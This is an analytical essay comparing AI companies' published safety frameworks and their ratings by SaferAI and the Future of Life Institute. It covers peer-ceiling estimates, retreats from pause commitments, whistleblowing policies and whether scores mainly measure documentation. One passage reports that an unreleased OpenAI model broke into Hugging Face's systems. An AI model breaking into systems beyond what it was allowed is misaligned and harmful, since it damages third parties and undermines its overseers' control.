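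Companies with similar totals can have very different frameworks. xAI and Amazon, for example, are two points apart overall. xAI got 22% for risk identification, partly because it published the steps by which AI could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. On security, it wrote only that it had put "appropriate information security standards" in place, and got 0%. Amazon spent nearly three pages on security, including the encryption standards it uses, and got 74%, the highest mark in that area. But it got only 11% for risk identification, partly because it did not explain why it left out manipulation and loss of control.

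SaferAI had a conflict of interest in scoring G42's framework, which placed third. SaferAI helped to write the framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in the study. Its staff also helped to develop the criteria and then scored the framework.

The score could still be fair. Advisers who know what a good framework should contain would presumably tell the company to include it. G42 got 90% on five criteria, including one for having a management committee devoted to risk, on which no other company got more than 25%. G42 named the officials who sit on its committee, so a reader can check that it deserved some credit, but whether it deserved 90% or 75% is a matter of judgement. Without G42, the median score would still be 18%.

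### How the ratings changed from 2024 to 2026

In its first round of ratings, in October 2024, SaferAI assessed how six companies searched their models for flaws and their strategies for modelling threats and reducing risk, according to TIME's *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*. It considered everything the companies had made public, including model cards and research papers. xAI got 0 out of 5, and Meta and Mistral were also rated "very weak".

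By the July 2025 round, which Semafor covered, SaferAI had switched to scoring frameworks alone. Stelling and colleagues give three reasons. A framework is a formal commitment to keep doing something, while a paper or model card may describe something the company did once. Large companies also publish more, so counting other documents could give them an advantage. And model cards vary so much in detail, even within one company, that they are hard to compare consistently.

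The change can lower a company's score, as Anthropic's case shows. In 2022 Anthropic published research on open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangers that nobody has listed in advance. The framework that SaferAI scored doesn't commit Anthropic to this, so Anthropic got 0% for looking for unknown risks. SaferAI says it couldn't tell from the research whether Anthropic still did this or had tried it only once. Scoring only frameworks treats such cases consistently, but companies get no credit for work they have described elsewhere.

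The change also means that the 2024 scores can't be compared with later ones. Anthropic had the top score in 2024, 2.2 out of 5, or 44%, and SaferAI gave it 35% in July 2025. SaferAI changed both the evidence and the scoring in between, so the nine-point difference can't be read as a decline. xAI appears to have risen from 0 to 18% after publishing its draft framework in February 2025. Mistral disappeared from the ratings because it had no framework to score. SaferAI says it keeps its method fixed so that outsiders can track progress, but that can only apply to the rounds since 2025.

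Comparisons since then are easier. Between July 2025 and the study, Anthropic went from 35% to 34%, Meta from 22% to 21%, and xAI from 18% to 16%, while OpenAI stayed at 33% and Google DeepMind at 20%. Only xAI and Google DeepMind updated their frameworks during the study. Anthropic and Meta each lost a point without changing their text, probably because the researchers rechecked every company's marks for consistency when one framework changed. If a recheck can move a score by a point, Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI doesn't mean much.

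Anthropic has since replaced the policy that SaferAI scored. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the scored version, 2.2, to 14 May 2025 and version 3.0 to 24 February 2026. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, traces the pause commitment from the first version through 2.2 and describes version 3.0 as a substantial update. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, but the study's 34% applies only to the old policy.

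The new policy could have lost marks on some criteria and gained them on others. Stelling and colleagues note that Anthropic removed its commitment to a unilateral pause, but credit it with explaining the change at length. Version 2.2 got 50% for its pause commitment. If version 3.0 got nothing for it and every other mark stayed the same, Anthropic would lose about 1.6 points and fall just behind OpenAI. But the new policy also has a section on how Anthropic chooses outside reviewers and what access they get, which could gain marks because SaferAI rewards outside review under several criteria.

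## The case that known safety measures are going unused

If one AI company can adopt a safety measure, its competitors probably can too. Stelling and colleagues give this as a reason to compare companies. They argue that when one company publishes detailed danger thresholds or hires an outside auditor, others have a harder time claiming that such steps are impractical or premature.

In Tech Brew's *AI labs score poor marks in safety group’s latest report card*, Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, blames competition and a lack of regulation for companies leaving usable safety measures unused. He says even companies with the best intentions have an incentive to rush out a product before a competitor does rather than spend the time making it safe. He wants something like the FDA, the American agency that approves medicines, so that companies would have to convince experts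 that a model is safe before selling it.

SaferAI's argument is about whether companies could do more, and Tegmark's is about why they don't. Competition explains some omissions better than others. A long round of testing delays a launch, so a company in a race has a reason to cut it short. Appointing a risk officer delays very little, so if a company hasn't appointed one, its managers may see little benefit in the post.

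### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues estimate how much companies could gain by copying each other. Using the usual weights, they calculate the score of an imaginary company that matches the highest mark any of the twelve companies got on each of the 65 criteria. They call this score the peer ceiling.

For example, Anthropic scores 75% for its risk officer and 10% for its advisory committee, which average 42.5% if both criteria count equally. OpenAI scores 0% and 90% on the same criteria, which average 45%. A company with an officer like Anthropic's and a committee like OpenAI's would average 82.5%.

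Across all the criteria, the peer ceiling is 54%, three times the median score of 18%. A company at the median is 82 points short of full marks. It could gain 36 of those points, or 44% of the shortfall, by copying what other companies have already written. To gain the other 46, it would have to go beyond anything in the twelve frameworks.

The split is very different from one dimension to another:

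| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling | Points short of 100 at the median | Points within the peer ceiling | Points beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% | 79 | 33 | 46 |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% | 84 | 31 | 53 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% | 83 | 22 | 61 |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 82 | 36 | 46 |

Copying would add 55 of the 80 missing points in governance (69%) and 22 of the 83 in risk analysis (27%). Stelling and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation of these numbers, that the problem in governance is adoption, since banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long used risk committees, risk officers and internal audits, while risk analysis for advanced AI may need methods that nobody has developed yet.

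Even Anthropic, the highest scorer at 34%, could gain 20 of the 66 percentage points it lacks by copying practices already in use at other companies.

The ceiling is only a rough boundary between the adoption gap and the knowledge gap, because it leaves out known measures that no current framework contains. For example, none of the twelve companies promises to let outside testers write their reports without interference, though any of them could already do so. An early version of OpenAI's framework also included a dedicated team effort to find new categories of risk, which the company thought feasible at the time. OpenAI later dropped it, so it does not count toward the ceiling.

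### A company assembled from five others

The governance ceiling is high because several companies have each written down something that most of the others lack:

- Microsoft gives named senior executives the authority to manage risks (75%).
- G42 has a management committee for AI risk (90%) and promises an outside audit every year (90%).
- NVIDIA commits to regular safety drills, so that staff practise their emergency plans (75%).
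- OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group (90%), and a committee of its board can review decisions (90%).
- Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Officer (75%) and a trust outside the board that receives its safety reports (75%).

At least one of these five companies has the highest or joint-highest score on each of the twenty governance criteria. None of the arrangements above requires a scientific advance, so governance is the best evidence that known safety measures are going unused.

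Each of the five still lacks much of what the others have, and very large corporations like Microsoft and Meta scored no more than 25% for governance overall. Stelling and colleagues raise the possibility that such companies have experience with corporate governance that they haven't put into their frameworks. If so, some of the 55 points reflect omissions from the frameworks, and the companies may already have the arrangements. Alternatively, governing advanced AI may require different practices from ordinary corporate governance, in which case the experience would help less.

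### How far to trust the ceiling

The peer ceiling uses the highest of twelve marks on each criterion, so generous mistakes tend to push it up. If SaferAI's researchers had a one-in-six chance of marking any given company a step too high, there would be an 89% chance (1 − (5/6)^12) that at least one company got too high a mark on a given criterion. The median is less sensitive to such mistakes because generous and harsh ones partly cancel out.

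However, a generous mark raises the ceiling only if it goes to a company at or near the top. Nine of the twelve companies got 0% for a management risk committee. If one of them had deserved 10%, or been given it by mistake, the ceiling would still be G42's 90%. The problem is worse when several companies are at or near the top. If four companies all deserved 50% on a criterion, the same odds would give a 52% chance that at least one of them got 75%.

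We can use SaferAI's governance marks to check how much such errors could matter. With equal weights, the twenty top marks average 75%, the same as the weighted figure. Reducing each mark by one step, so that 90% becomes 75% and 75% becomes 50%, lowers the ceiling to 54%. This correction is much harsher than the one-in-six odds would justify, and the ceiling is still 34 points above the median.

Some companies may also find it easier than others to make ambitious promises. Stelling and colleagues treat five companies as leaders in AI capabilities: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the top mark went to a company outside this group. Perhaps the five could learn from the others, but the others may also be under less pressure to carry out what they write.

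This especially affects governance, where G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA alone hold eight of the twenty top marks. Comparing only the five leading developers, again with equal weights, lowers the governance ceiling from 75% to 63%. If all of those marks are also a step too high, the ceiling falls to 42%. That is still about twice the median, so the finding that companies could promise much more on governance holds even with both changes.

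A practice that suits one company may not suit another. Naver got 90% for saying how often it will test its models: every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Anthropic's policy also set a three-month interval until October 2024, when the company changed it to six months. According to the policy's changelog, the shorter interval made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. A company that copied Naver might have the same problem.

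No company has tried all the best practices together. OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations and its leadership decides. At Anthropic, the risk officer approves some decisions, and at Microsoft, designated executives have the authority. A company that copied all of these arrangements would need to settle who has the final say when the people in these roles disagree. Banks have worked out how to divide such roles, so the problem is probably solvable, but no AI company has shown that the combination works.

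It's harder to say how much safer the imaginary company would be. SaferAI checks whether a framework describes a process, so a company could get a high mark for outside audits even if its auditors lack the expertise. Stelling and colleagues therefore claim that closing the gap could make AI substantially safer, provided that better frameworks go along with lower risk. The peer ceiling is good evidence that companies could commit to more, but much weaker evidence about how much harm those commitments would prevent.

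### The retreat from pause commitments

Stopping work on a model requires no scientific discovery, so the pause commitment looks like a known measure that any company could adopt. According to the Future of Life Institute, four companies have moved away from their pause commitments. They changed them in different ways, and some explained their changes better than others.

#### Anthropic

According to GovAI, Anthropic committed in its first Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of AI capability. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, under which the company might have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

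The commitment was always somewhat conditional. Version 2.2 let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if another developer went ahead without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic promised that in that case it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, drops the general promise to pause alone. Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem, in which developers acting separately get a worse result than they could by acting together. It argues that if one developer stopped to work on safety while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen but considers it likely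 enough to prepare for.

The new policy lists both what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep risks low. For models that could help expert-backed teams make new biological or chemical weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use. For the industry, it recommends stronger safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to get around, which would probably require security at around level 4 on a scale from the research organization RAND.

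This is an unusually direct record of a shortfall, since Anthropic states both what it thinks is needed and what it will promise on its own. Not all of the shortfall belongs to the adoption gap, though. For the most capable models, Anthropic plans ambitious research projects on security, which it wouldn't need if it could already buy adequate security. Anthropic (2026) announced in April 2026 that it had launched these projects.

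Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it has contained those risks. Anthropic will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

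Another of Anthropic's promises resembles SaferAI's feasibility argument. If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. The company itself decides whether any of these situations has occurred, and it admits that it will often have too little information to be sure.

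Version 3.1 added that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. The company points out that it already had this freedom, which does not commit it to anything outsiders could hold it to.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI wrote in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework that it may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause.

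OpenAI set conditions for making such an adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are stricter than a plain right to match competitors, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them.

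In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, OpenAI still committed to halt development at its "Critical" thresholds, and it shared the top mark of 50% for its pause commitment. The text may soon change again. On 18 August 2026 the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had found that its upcoming model Astra may have reached a critical level of hacking ability, and another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

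#### Google DeepMind and Meta

The evidence on the other two companies is thinner. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had backslid on its own commitments.

SaferAI's comparison of two versions of Google DeepMind's framework also supports this case. Version 3.0, unlike version 2.0, allows the company to consider how much risk its model adds relative to competitors' models when it decides on deployment. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes they tracked in that revision.

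The Meta framework they scored clearly committed the company to stop development if safeguards failed. But the commitment applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta's model could be exempt if a competitor's was equally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute gives no reasons from either company in its findings on safety frameworks.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has made a general case for flexibility, which Stelling and colleagues summarise. It warns that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. Google DeepMind and Meta may hold a similar view, but the Forum's argument isn't evidence of why either company changed its text.

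### Unwilling to pause, or unwilling to pause alone

These changes could mean that companies don't want to pause at all, or that each refuses to pause alone. What a government would need to do depends on which is true. Suppose two companies have models they can't yet make safe. If both would rather pause together than race, and their only fear is stopping alone, they mainly need a reliable way to check on each other. But if each would prefer to continue while the other stops, checks alone won't work, and someone has to enforce the pause.

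According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI publicly endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced AI within days of each other, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause. The institute notes that each statement came with heavy conditions. Several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to go first, and none defined what would trigger the pause or who would decide whether to end it.

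Of the AI companies, Anthropic has given the best evidence that it would pause if others did too. It published its reasoning and promised to delay when it has a clear lead. A firm that only wanted to win would find that promise the hardest to make, because it would want to use its lead. But Anthropic can rewrite its policy with its board's approval, and has done so several times.

A company that leaves safety measures unused only because of its competitors should also want laws that bind everyone. The institute's recommendations suggest that some companies don't. It told OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their public policy positions consistent with their stated commitments to safety. The institute campaigns for strong regulation, so it is not a neutral judge of consistency, but comparing a company's policy positions with its safety commitments is still a fair test.

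This evidence makes it plausible that Anthropic made its change because it refused to act alone, and possible that OpenAI changed for the same reason. There is too little evidence to judge whether this was true of Google DeepMind or Meta.

One of the institute's reviewers objected that, across the industry, developers need not apply their rules strictly when competitors don't follow similar practices. Even if the companies are sincere, one company's exception can trigger another's. Suppose a new company releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards. OpenAI may then relax its requirements if its conditions are met, and Google DeepMind can count its own model as adding less risk because OpenAI's is already out. Standards fall step by step, although no company intended to lower them across the industry. Anthropic similarly worries that the weakest developer will set the pace, which is why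 it also recommends third-party oversight of all leading developers.

Pausing is therefore a poor fit for the peer-ceiling argument. A company can gain some benefit from hiring an auditor whatever its competitors do, but pausing alone might reduce the total risk very little, and in Anthropic's view could even increase it. The industry as a whole is still not using a known measure, but one company copying another's old promise to pause would not fix that.

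### What companies did after the ratings named a cheap fix

Whistleblowing policies are a better test of whether companies will adopt easy measures, because a company can write and publish one without slowing its research or waiting for its competitors. Yet in July 2026 only two of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI, had published one, according to the Future of Life Institute. Google DeepMind and Meta had given the institute some details in its survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

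The published policies also have gaps. Reviewers gave credit for anonymous reporting channels and for covering problems specific to AI, such as violations of a safety framework. But even the highest-scoring companies scored at or near zero on later parts of the process, such as standards for investigating a report. Companies in other industries have investigated employees' complaints for decades, so this also looks like a failure to adopt a known practice.

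Tegmark believes the ratings are having an effect. In December 2025 he gave Tech Brew the example of Google's openness about its whistleblower policy. In July 2026 he told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and that the number of companies answering it was a sign that they care.

The record of survey responses is more mixed. The number of companies answering stayed at five between December 2025 and July 2026, because Meta joined and xAI dropped out. An answer also shows only that somebody at the company filled in a form. Tegmark may well know of internal discussions that outsiders can't see, but he runs the organization whose influence he is describing.

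Some other changes came when safety ratings could have prompted them, but they have other likely causes. In March 2026, Anthropic posted a new version of its policy on reporting violations and protecting staff from retaliation. It added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. Anthropic's announcement connects the update to version 3.0 of its framework and doesn't mention any rating.

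New laws are another explanation. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit the legal requirements in California and the EU. A rater could count such a document as progress, but OpenAI says it wrote the framework because of the laws. The Future of Life Institute itself links the fuller frameworks at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to approaching legal deadlines.

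xAI's history illustrates the difficulty. The company published its draft framework four months after SaferAI gave it 0 out of 5. Someone could tell this as a story about a bad rating shaming a company into action. But xAI had also promised in Seoul to publish a framework by the next summit, which took place that same month. It might have done so if SaferAI had never existed.

The clearest case of a rater influencing a company is G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write. But SaferAI did this by advising G42 directly, and a published score may have much less effect. Without G42's marks, the governance ceiling would be about four points lower, again with equal weights.

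Stelling and colleagues argue that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They cite four works in support, but one is a study of contraceptive knowledge among Nigerian teenagers, presumably included by mistake, and judging by their titles, the other three are about corporate responsibility and the shaming of offenders in general. The idea is plausible for AI companies, which compete hard for researchers, but it needs evidence from those companies.

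Showing that a rating caused a change would require comparing items that raters criticised with similar items that they did not, ideally before any law covered either. A company could also say that a rating changed its mind. At least one has instead publicly rejected its grade. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models' weights, since businesses that use such models can add their own safety controls. It also argued that having a few companies decide in private what is safe would itself be a risk.

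Mistral's objection has some force for indicators about controlling a model after release, because a company can't monitor every copy that others run on their own computers. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published whistleblowing policy, or why it still hadn't published the framework it promised in Seoul, since a company can publish both and still release its models' weights.

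## The case that the scores mainly measure documentation

Both raters concede that a company could score badly because it publishes little. If this happens often, the differences in scores reflect the companies' publishing habits more than the safety measures they use.

### What the raters concede

The Future of Life Institute struggles to tell whether a company does poor safety work or is just poorly transparent about it, so its staff chose indicators on which they could find meaningful differences between companies. The institute says its focus on what it can document may undervalue safety culture.

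If reviewers can only compare companies on subjects that some of them write about, this choice of indicators probably favours the companies that write the most.

Stelling and colleagues note that SaferAI's scores may underrate a company with strong internal practices and a sparse framework, and overrate one with detailed commitments and poor follow-through. Without independent audits, outsiders can't tell which kind of company they are looking at.

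SaferAI also gives credit for a process without judging its quality, so a company can score well on its danger thresholds even if it sets them so high that it releases a dangerous model without noticing.

A rubric from GovAI keeps these issues apart. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, propose that graders ask three questions about a framework:

- Effectiveness: would it keep risks acceptable if the company followed it?
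- Adherence: will the company follow it?
- Assurance: can outsiders confirm either of these things?

In a made-up example illustrating the rubric, a framework gets an A for transparency, which is part of assurance, but a D for how likely it is to keep risks acceptable and an E for how feasible its commitments are. A single overall score would hide these differences. In the rubric's terms, the argument that safety scores mainly measure documentation is that raters mostly measure transparency and then treat the result as a measure of effectiveness and adherence.

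A company's adherence to its safety framework is especially hard to grade from outside. Graders would need to know whether the company gives its safety staff enough time and money, rewards them for following the framework, and protects them from interference by the product team. Alaga and colleagues suggest that graders could use expert surveys, repeated surveys with a discussion in between, or audits that give auditors confidential information and access to key staff.

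The AI Safety Index has seven reviewers and most resembles a small expert survey. Alaga and colleagues would prefer more than 20 participants, though they accept that relevant expertise is scarce.

### How missing words lower a score

Google DeepMind scored one point below Meta in SaferAI's study, even though its framework is the only one of the twelve companies' to cover all four areas that SaferAI suggests (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research). Stelling and colleagues attribute its lower score partly to wording. Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", while Meta commits more explicitly to modelling risks and monitoring its models after release.

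Reviewers for the AI Safety Index, who also looked at how the companies tested their models, gave Google DeepMind a C+ in Risk Assessment and Meta a D+. SaferAI's ranking therefore doesn't show that Google DeepMind does less safety work than Meta.

But the low marks reflect more than style. Even with its wider evidence, the Future of Life Institute could not work out which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of top executives. Either nobody has that power or the company has not explained who does.

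A score can also depend on which document the raters pick. SaferAI scored only Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy because it was more comprehensive than the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025. But the newer framework describes how Anthropic detects serious incidents and reports them to the authorities, which is the sort of commitment SaferAI rewards.

The problem is clearest in the Index's Risk Assessment domain. Staff wrote "Not Mentioned" in the grading sheets where they found no evidence of a test. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral have this entry for both biological weapons and hacking, and reviewers gave all three an F in the domain. The companies may have run no tests, or run some and kept the results private. Z.ai's F has a firmer basis, because Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing.

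Publishing more doesn't always raise a company's grade, and a company with bad news may do better by keeping quiet. OpenAI said in its survey response that it has no written requirement to notify any outside body about serious incidents. The institute now recommends that OpenAI commit to telling the authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. For Mistral and xAI, the corresponding entry is "No information found", so either could have the same gap without having admitted it.

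### The companies that did not answer

xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's 2026 survey. The five companies that did answer took the top five places in the Index.

The same thing happened in December 2025, when xAI answered and came fourth, while Meta did not answer and came sixth. By July 2026, Meta had answered and risen to fourth, while xAI had not answered and had dropped to seventh.

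This pattern is equally consistent with reviewers rewarding companies for handing over information and with careful companies being more willing to answer. Z.ai also took fifth place by only 0.01 points in July and 0.02 in December, so a slightly different grade from one reviewer could have broken the pattern.

DeepSeek answered neither survey, yet its score fell by 0.55 between the two editions, slightly more than xAI's, which fell by 0.52. A company can therefore lose half a point without changing how it treats the survey, so xAI's score need not have fallen mainly because it didn't answer. Meta's score may also have risen for another reason, since it published a more detailed framework and reported more tests.

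### Mistral and open models

The survey gave Mistral a chance to describe safety work it had not published. Tegmark told the news agency AFP that the institute had contacted the company "many, many times" without a response. In the same article, carried by NDTV, Mistral objected that the Index does not suit its approach to developing models, much as it did to Axios.

The objection is partly right about the safety tests in the Current Harms domain, which leave out any controls that a business adds. But releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, doesn't by itself lead to a failing grade. Mistral and Z.ai both release them, and Mistral got an F in that domain while Z.ai got a C-.

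For Risk Assessment, the objection supports the opposite conclusion. If OpenAI discovers a danger after release, it can add a safeguard or withdraw the model. Mistral can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, so it has more reason to test its models before release. It could publish the results on the day it releases the weights.

Mistral may also have a safety framework that the public can't see, since it signed the EU's code of practice and may have given one to the EU's AI Office. If so, its F in Safety Frameworks shows only that the institute had no framework to read. Keeping the framework private would still break the promise Mistral made in Seoul to publish one, but it would be a much smaller failing than having none.

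### Chinese companies and national rules

The same issue is larger for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, because the state imposes many of their duties. Chinese rules require companies to file details of their algorithms, assess the security of their models before deployment, and label AI-made content. Penalties include suspension of a service and fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. The Index's reviewers could therefore miss a safety assessment that a company has submitted to Chinese officials.

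The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to compare American and Chinese companies fairly, because American companies often make voluntary commitments while Chinese companies often work under draft laws and government standards. The institute notes that it's not obvious which of these a company is more likely to follow.

As with watermarking, some of the evidence on incident reporting is a description of Chinese law, which reveals little about the companies. The grading sheet has the same text for all three Chinese companies, stating that the law requires them to remove unlawful content, retrain their models where necessary and report to the authorities. Reviewers learn from this what the companies must do, but not whether they do it, and the institute points out that the rule isn't directly about catastrophic risks. Another indicator covers reports to the G7, and the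 sheet includes a note that none of the three companies comes from a G7 country.

National rules are a weaker excuse when it comes to the most severe dangers. The institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the risks of the most advanced models. A Shenzhen regulation requires risk assessments for high-risk AI, but it doesn't apply to these three companies' models, which come from other parts of the country. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication among the risks, but its testing requirement covers only hacking. The companies' private filings therefore probably don't contain the tests for biological weapons that reviewers were looking for.

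Chinese law may even have raised some grades. The institute says the ratings of all three companies largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own safety leadership.

### An index that measures only disclosure

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index is a useful comparison because its researchers don't claim that it measures safety. It scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they reveal, from the sources of their training data to how many people use their models. Some of these indicators, including whistleblower protection, risk thresholds, outside risk testing and rewards for reporting flaws, resemble those in the safety ratings.

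The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how quickly a disclosure score can change. For the first edition, in October 2023, researchers collected public information on ten companies. Scores ran from 12 to 54, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. About half a year later, the researchers scored 14 developers on the same indicators but asked companies to submit reports, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score rose from 37 to 58.

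*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this increase to information that companies had not published before. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and for three of them it earned about half of their points. They had enough time to fill in a report but little time to change how they built models. A safety rating that relies on published text could also rise with little change in practice.

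The average fell 17 points to 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers had changed the indicators and set a higher bar for several of them, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much company secrecy changed. Participation also fell, with only 30% of the companies they contacted agreeing to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

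Wan and colleagues found that companies scored considerably higher if they wrote their own reports and worked with the researchers to update them. But in 2025 Anthropic left the researchers to gather its information and still disclosed more than OpenAI, which had written its own report.

If the safety ratings measured only how open a company is, the most transparent companies should also do best on safety. IBM is an exception. It scored 95 in 2025, the highest score in the history of Stanford's transparency index, but METR's December 2025 list of published safety frameworks did not include one from IBM, so SaferAI would have had no framework to score.

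DeepSeek is another exception. It scored 32 for transparency, close to the average of 36 for a middle group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. But its 0.47 on the AI Safety Index is far below all three companies' scores. By contrast, xAI and Mistral are near the bottom of both indexes.

General openness therefore can't explain most of the spread in safety scores, but openness about how companies handle severe risks still could. DeepSeek, for example, may reveal a fair amount about how it builds its models but very little about how it handles severe risks, and the safety raters give credit only for disclosures about risk handling.

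### Ranking the companies without Information Sharing

The AI Safety Index has one domain, Information Sharing, that is openly about disclosure. If disclosure mattered only there, removing the domain should shrink the spread or change the order. The institute publishes letters rather than numbers for each domain, so the last two columns here use the lowest number that fits each letter and come out below the official scores:

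| Company | Official score | Six domains, from letters | Without Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.55 | 2.40 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.95 | 1.80 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.00 |

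The order barely changes. Alibaba overtakes Z.ai, but it is already ahead in the middle column, so the swap comes from using letter grades, not from dropping the domain. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral narrows from 2.43 to 2.40.

This result doesn't rule out an effect of documentation on scores in the other five domains, because they depend on documents too. Only nine of the 29 indicators that concern promises or disclosures are in Information Sharing. Removing that domain leaves 20 such indicators out of 27, so their share falls only from 78% to 74%.

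The Current Harms domain is a better test because six of its nine indicators are test scores or recorded events. Anthropic also leads there, with a B-, while xAI and Mistral fail. Some of the difference in grades therefore remains even where companies have the least control over the evidence.

In Risk Assessment, OpenAI got a C+ while two of the Chinese companies, Z.ai and Alibaba, got an F, a difference of 2.3 points. In Current Harms, the difference was only 0.3, with OpenAI at a C and the other two at a C-. We would expect this pattern if the scores mainly measure documentation, because Z.ai and Alibaba do much better when reviewers have evidence that the companies did not write themselves.

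Another explanation is that the domains cover different things, so Z.ai and Alibaba could deserve both grades. A model may reliably refuse harmful requests in a standard test even though its developer never checked whether it could help someone make a weapon.

### Why silence may deserve a low score

SaferAI's researchers chose criteria that they think companies should document publicly, so they don't see a low score for a sparse framework as a mistake. Companies may worry that detailed commitments expose them to legal liability. Stelling and colleagues reply that this exposure is part of the accountability frameworks are meant to provide.

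Alaga and colleagues also want graders to penalise companies for a lack of transparency. If a commitment is vague, readers can disagree about what the company has promised, which makes it hard to judge whether the promise would work or whether the company has kept it. They suggest that a framework should be detailed enough for someone outside the company to carry it out, much as a scientific paper should let other researchers repeat an experiment.

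Publication also makes it harder for a company to abandon a commitment without outsiders noticing. Critics could show that Anthropic had weakened its pause commitment because they could compare the new policy with earlier versions. On this view, publishing a framework is itself a known safety measure, and a company that doesn't publish one contributes to the adoption gap whatever it does in private.

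I think this argument is right about publication but doesn't show much about other safeguards. A bank can turn down a borrower who refuses to show any accounts without claiming that the borrower is broke. Similarly, a low grade for a company that reveals nothing about its safety work gives customers and regulators a sound reason for caution, but it's weak evidence that the company skips a particular test.

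### What the new laws could reveal

Companies will not be able to keep all of this private for much longer. The Future of Life Institute compares its indicators with four sets of rules:

- California's SB 53 requires more than a published framework. When large developers release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the authorities.
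- On top of a framework, the EU's code of practice commits companies to supplying a report on each model, which covers how the model should behave and includes its system prompt. They must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity.
- New York's RAISE Act requires similar summaries of risk assessments and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).
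- Illinois's SB 315 also requires the summaries, and adds a yearly outside audit from 2028.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the EU's voluntary code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, Meta declined, and the three Chinese companies have taken no public position.

These laws make the documentation reading easier to test. If poor documentation caused most of the spread in scores, the gap should narrow soon after the low-scoring companies have to publish. Most of the change should be in Safety Frameworks and Risk Assessment, while the models' results on outside safety tests should stay about the same. If those companies publish everything the law requires and still score badly, their own documents will show which measures they lack, which would favour the adoption reading.

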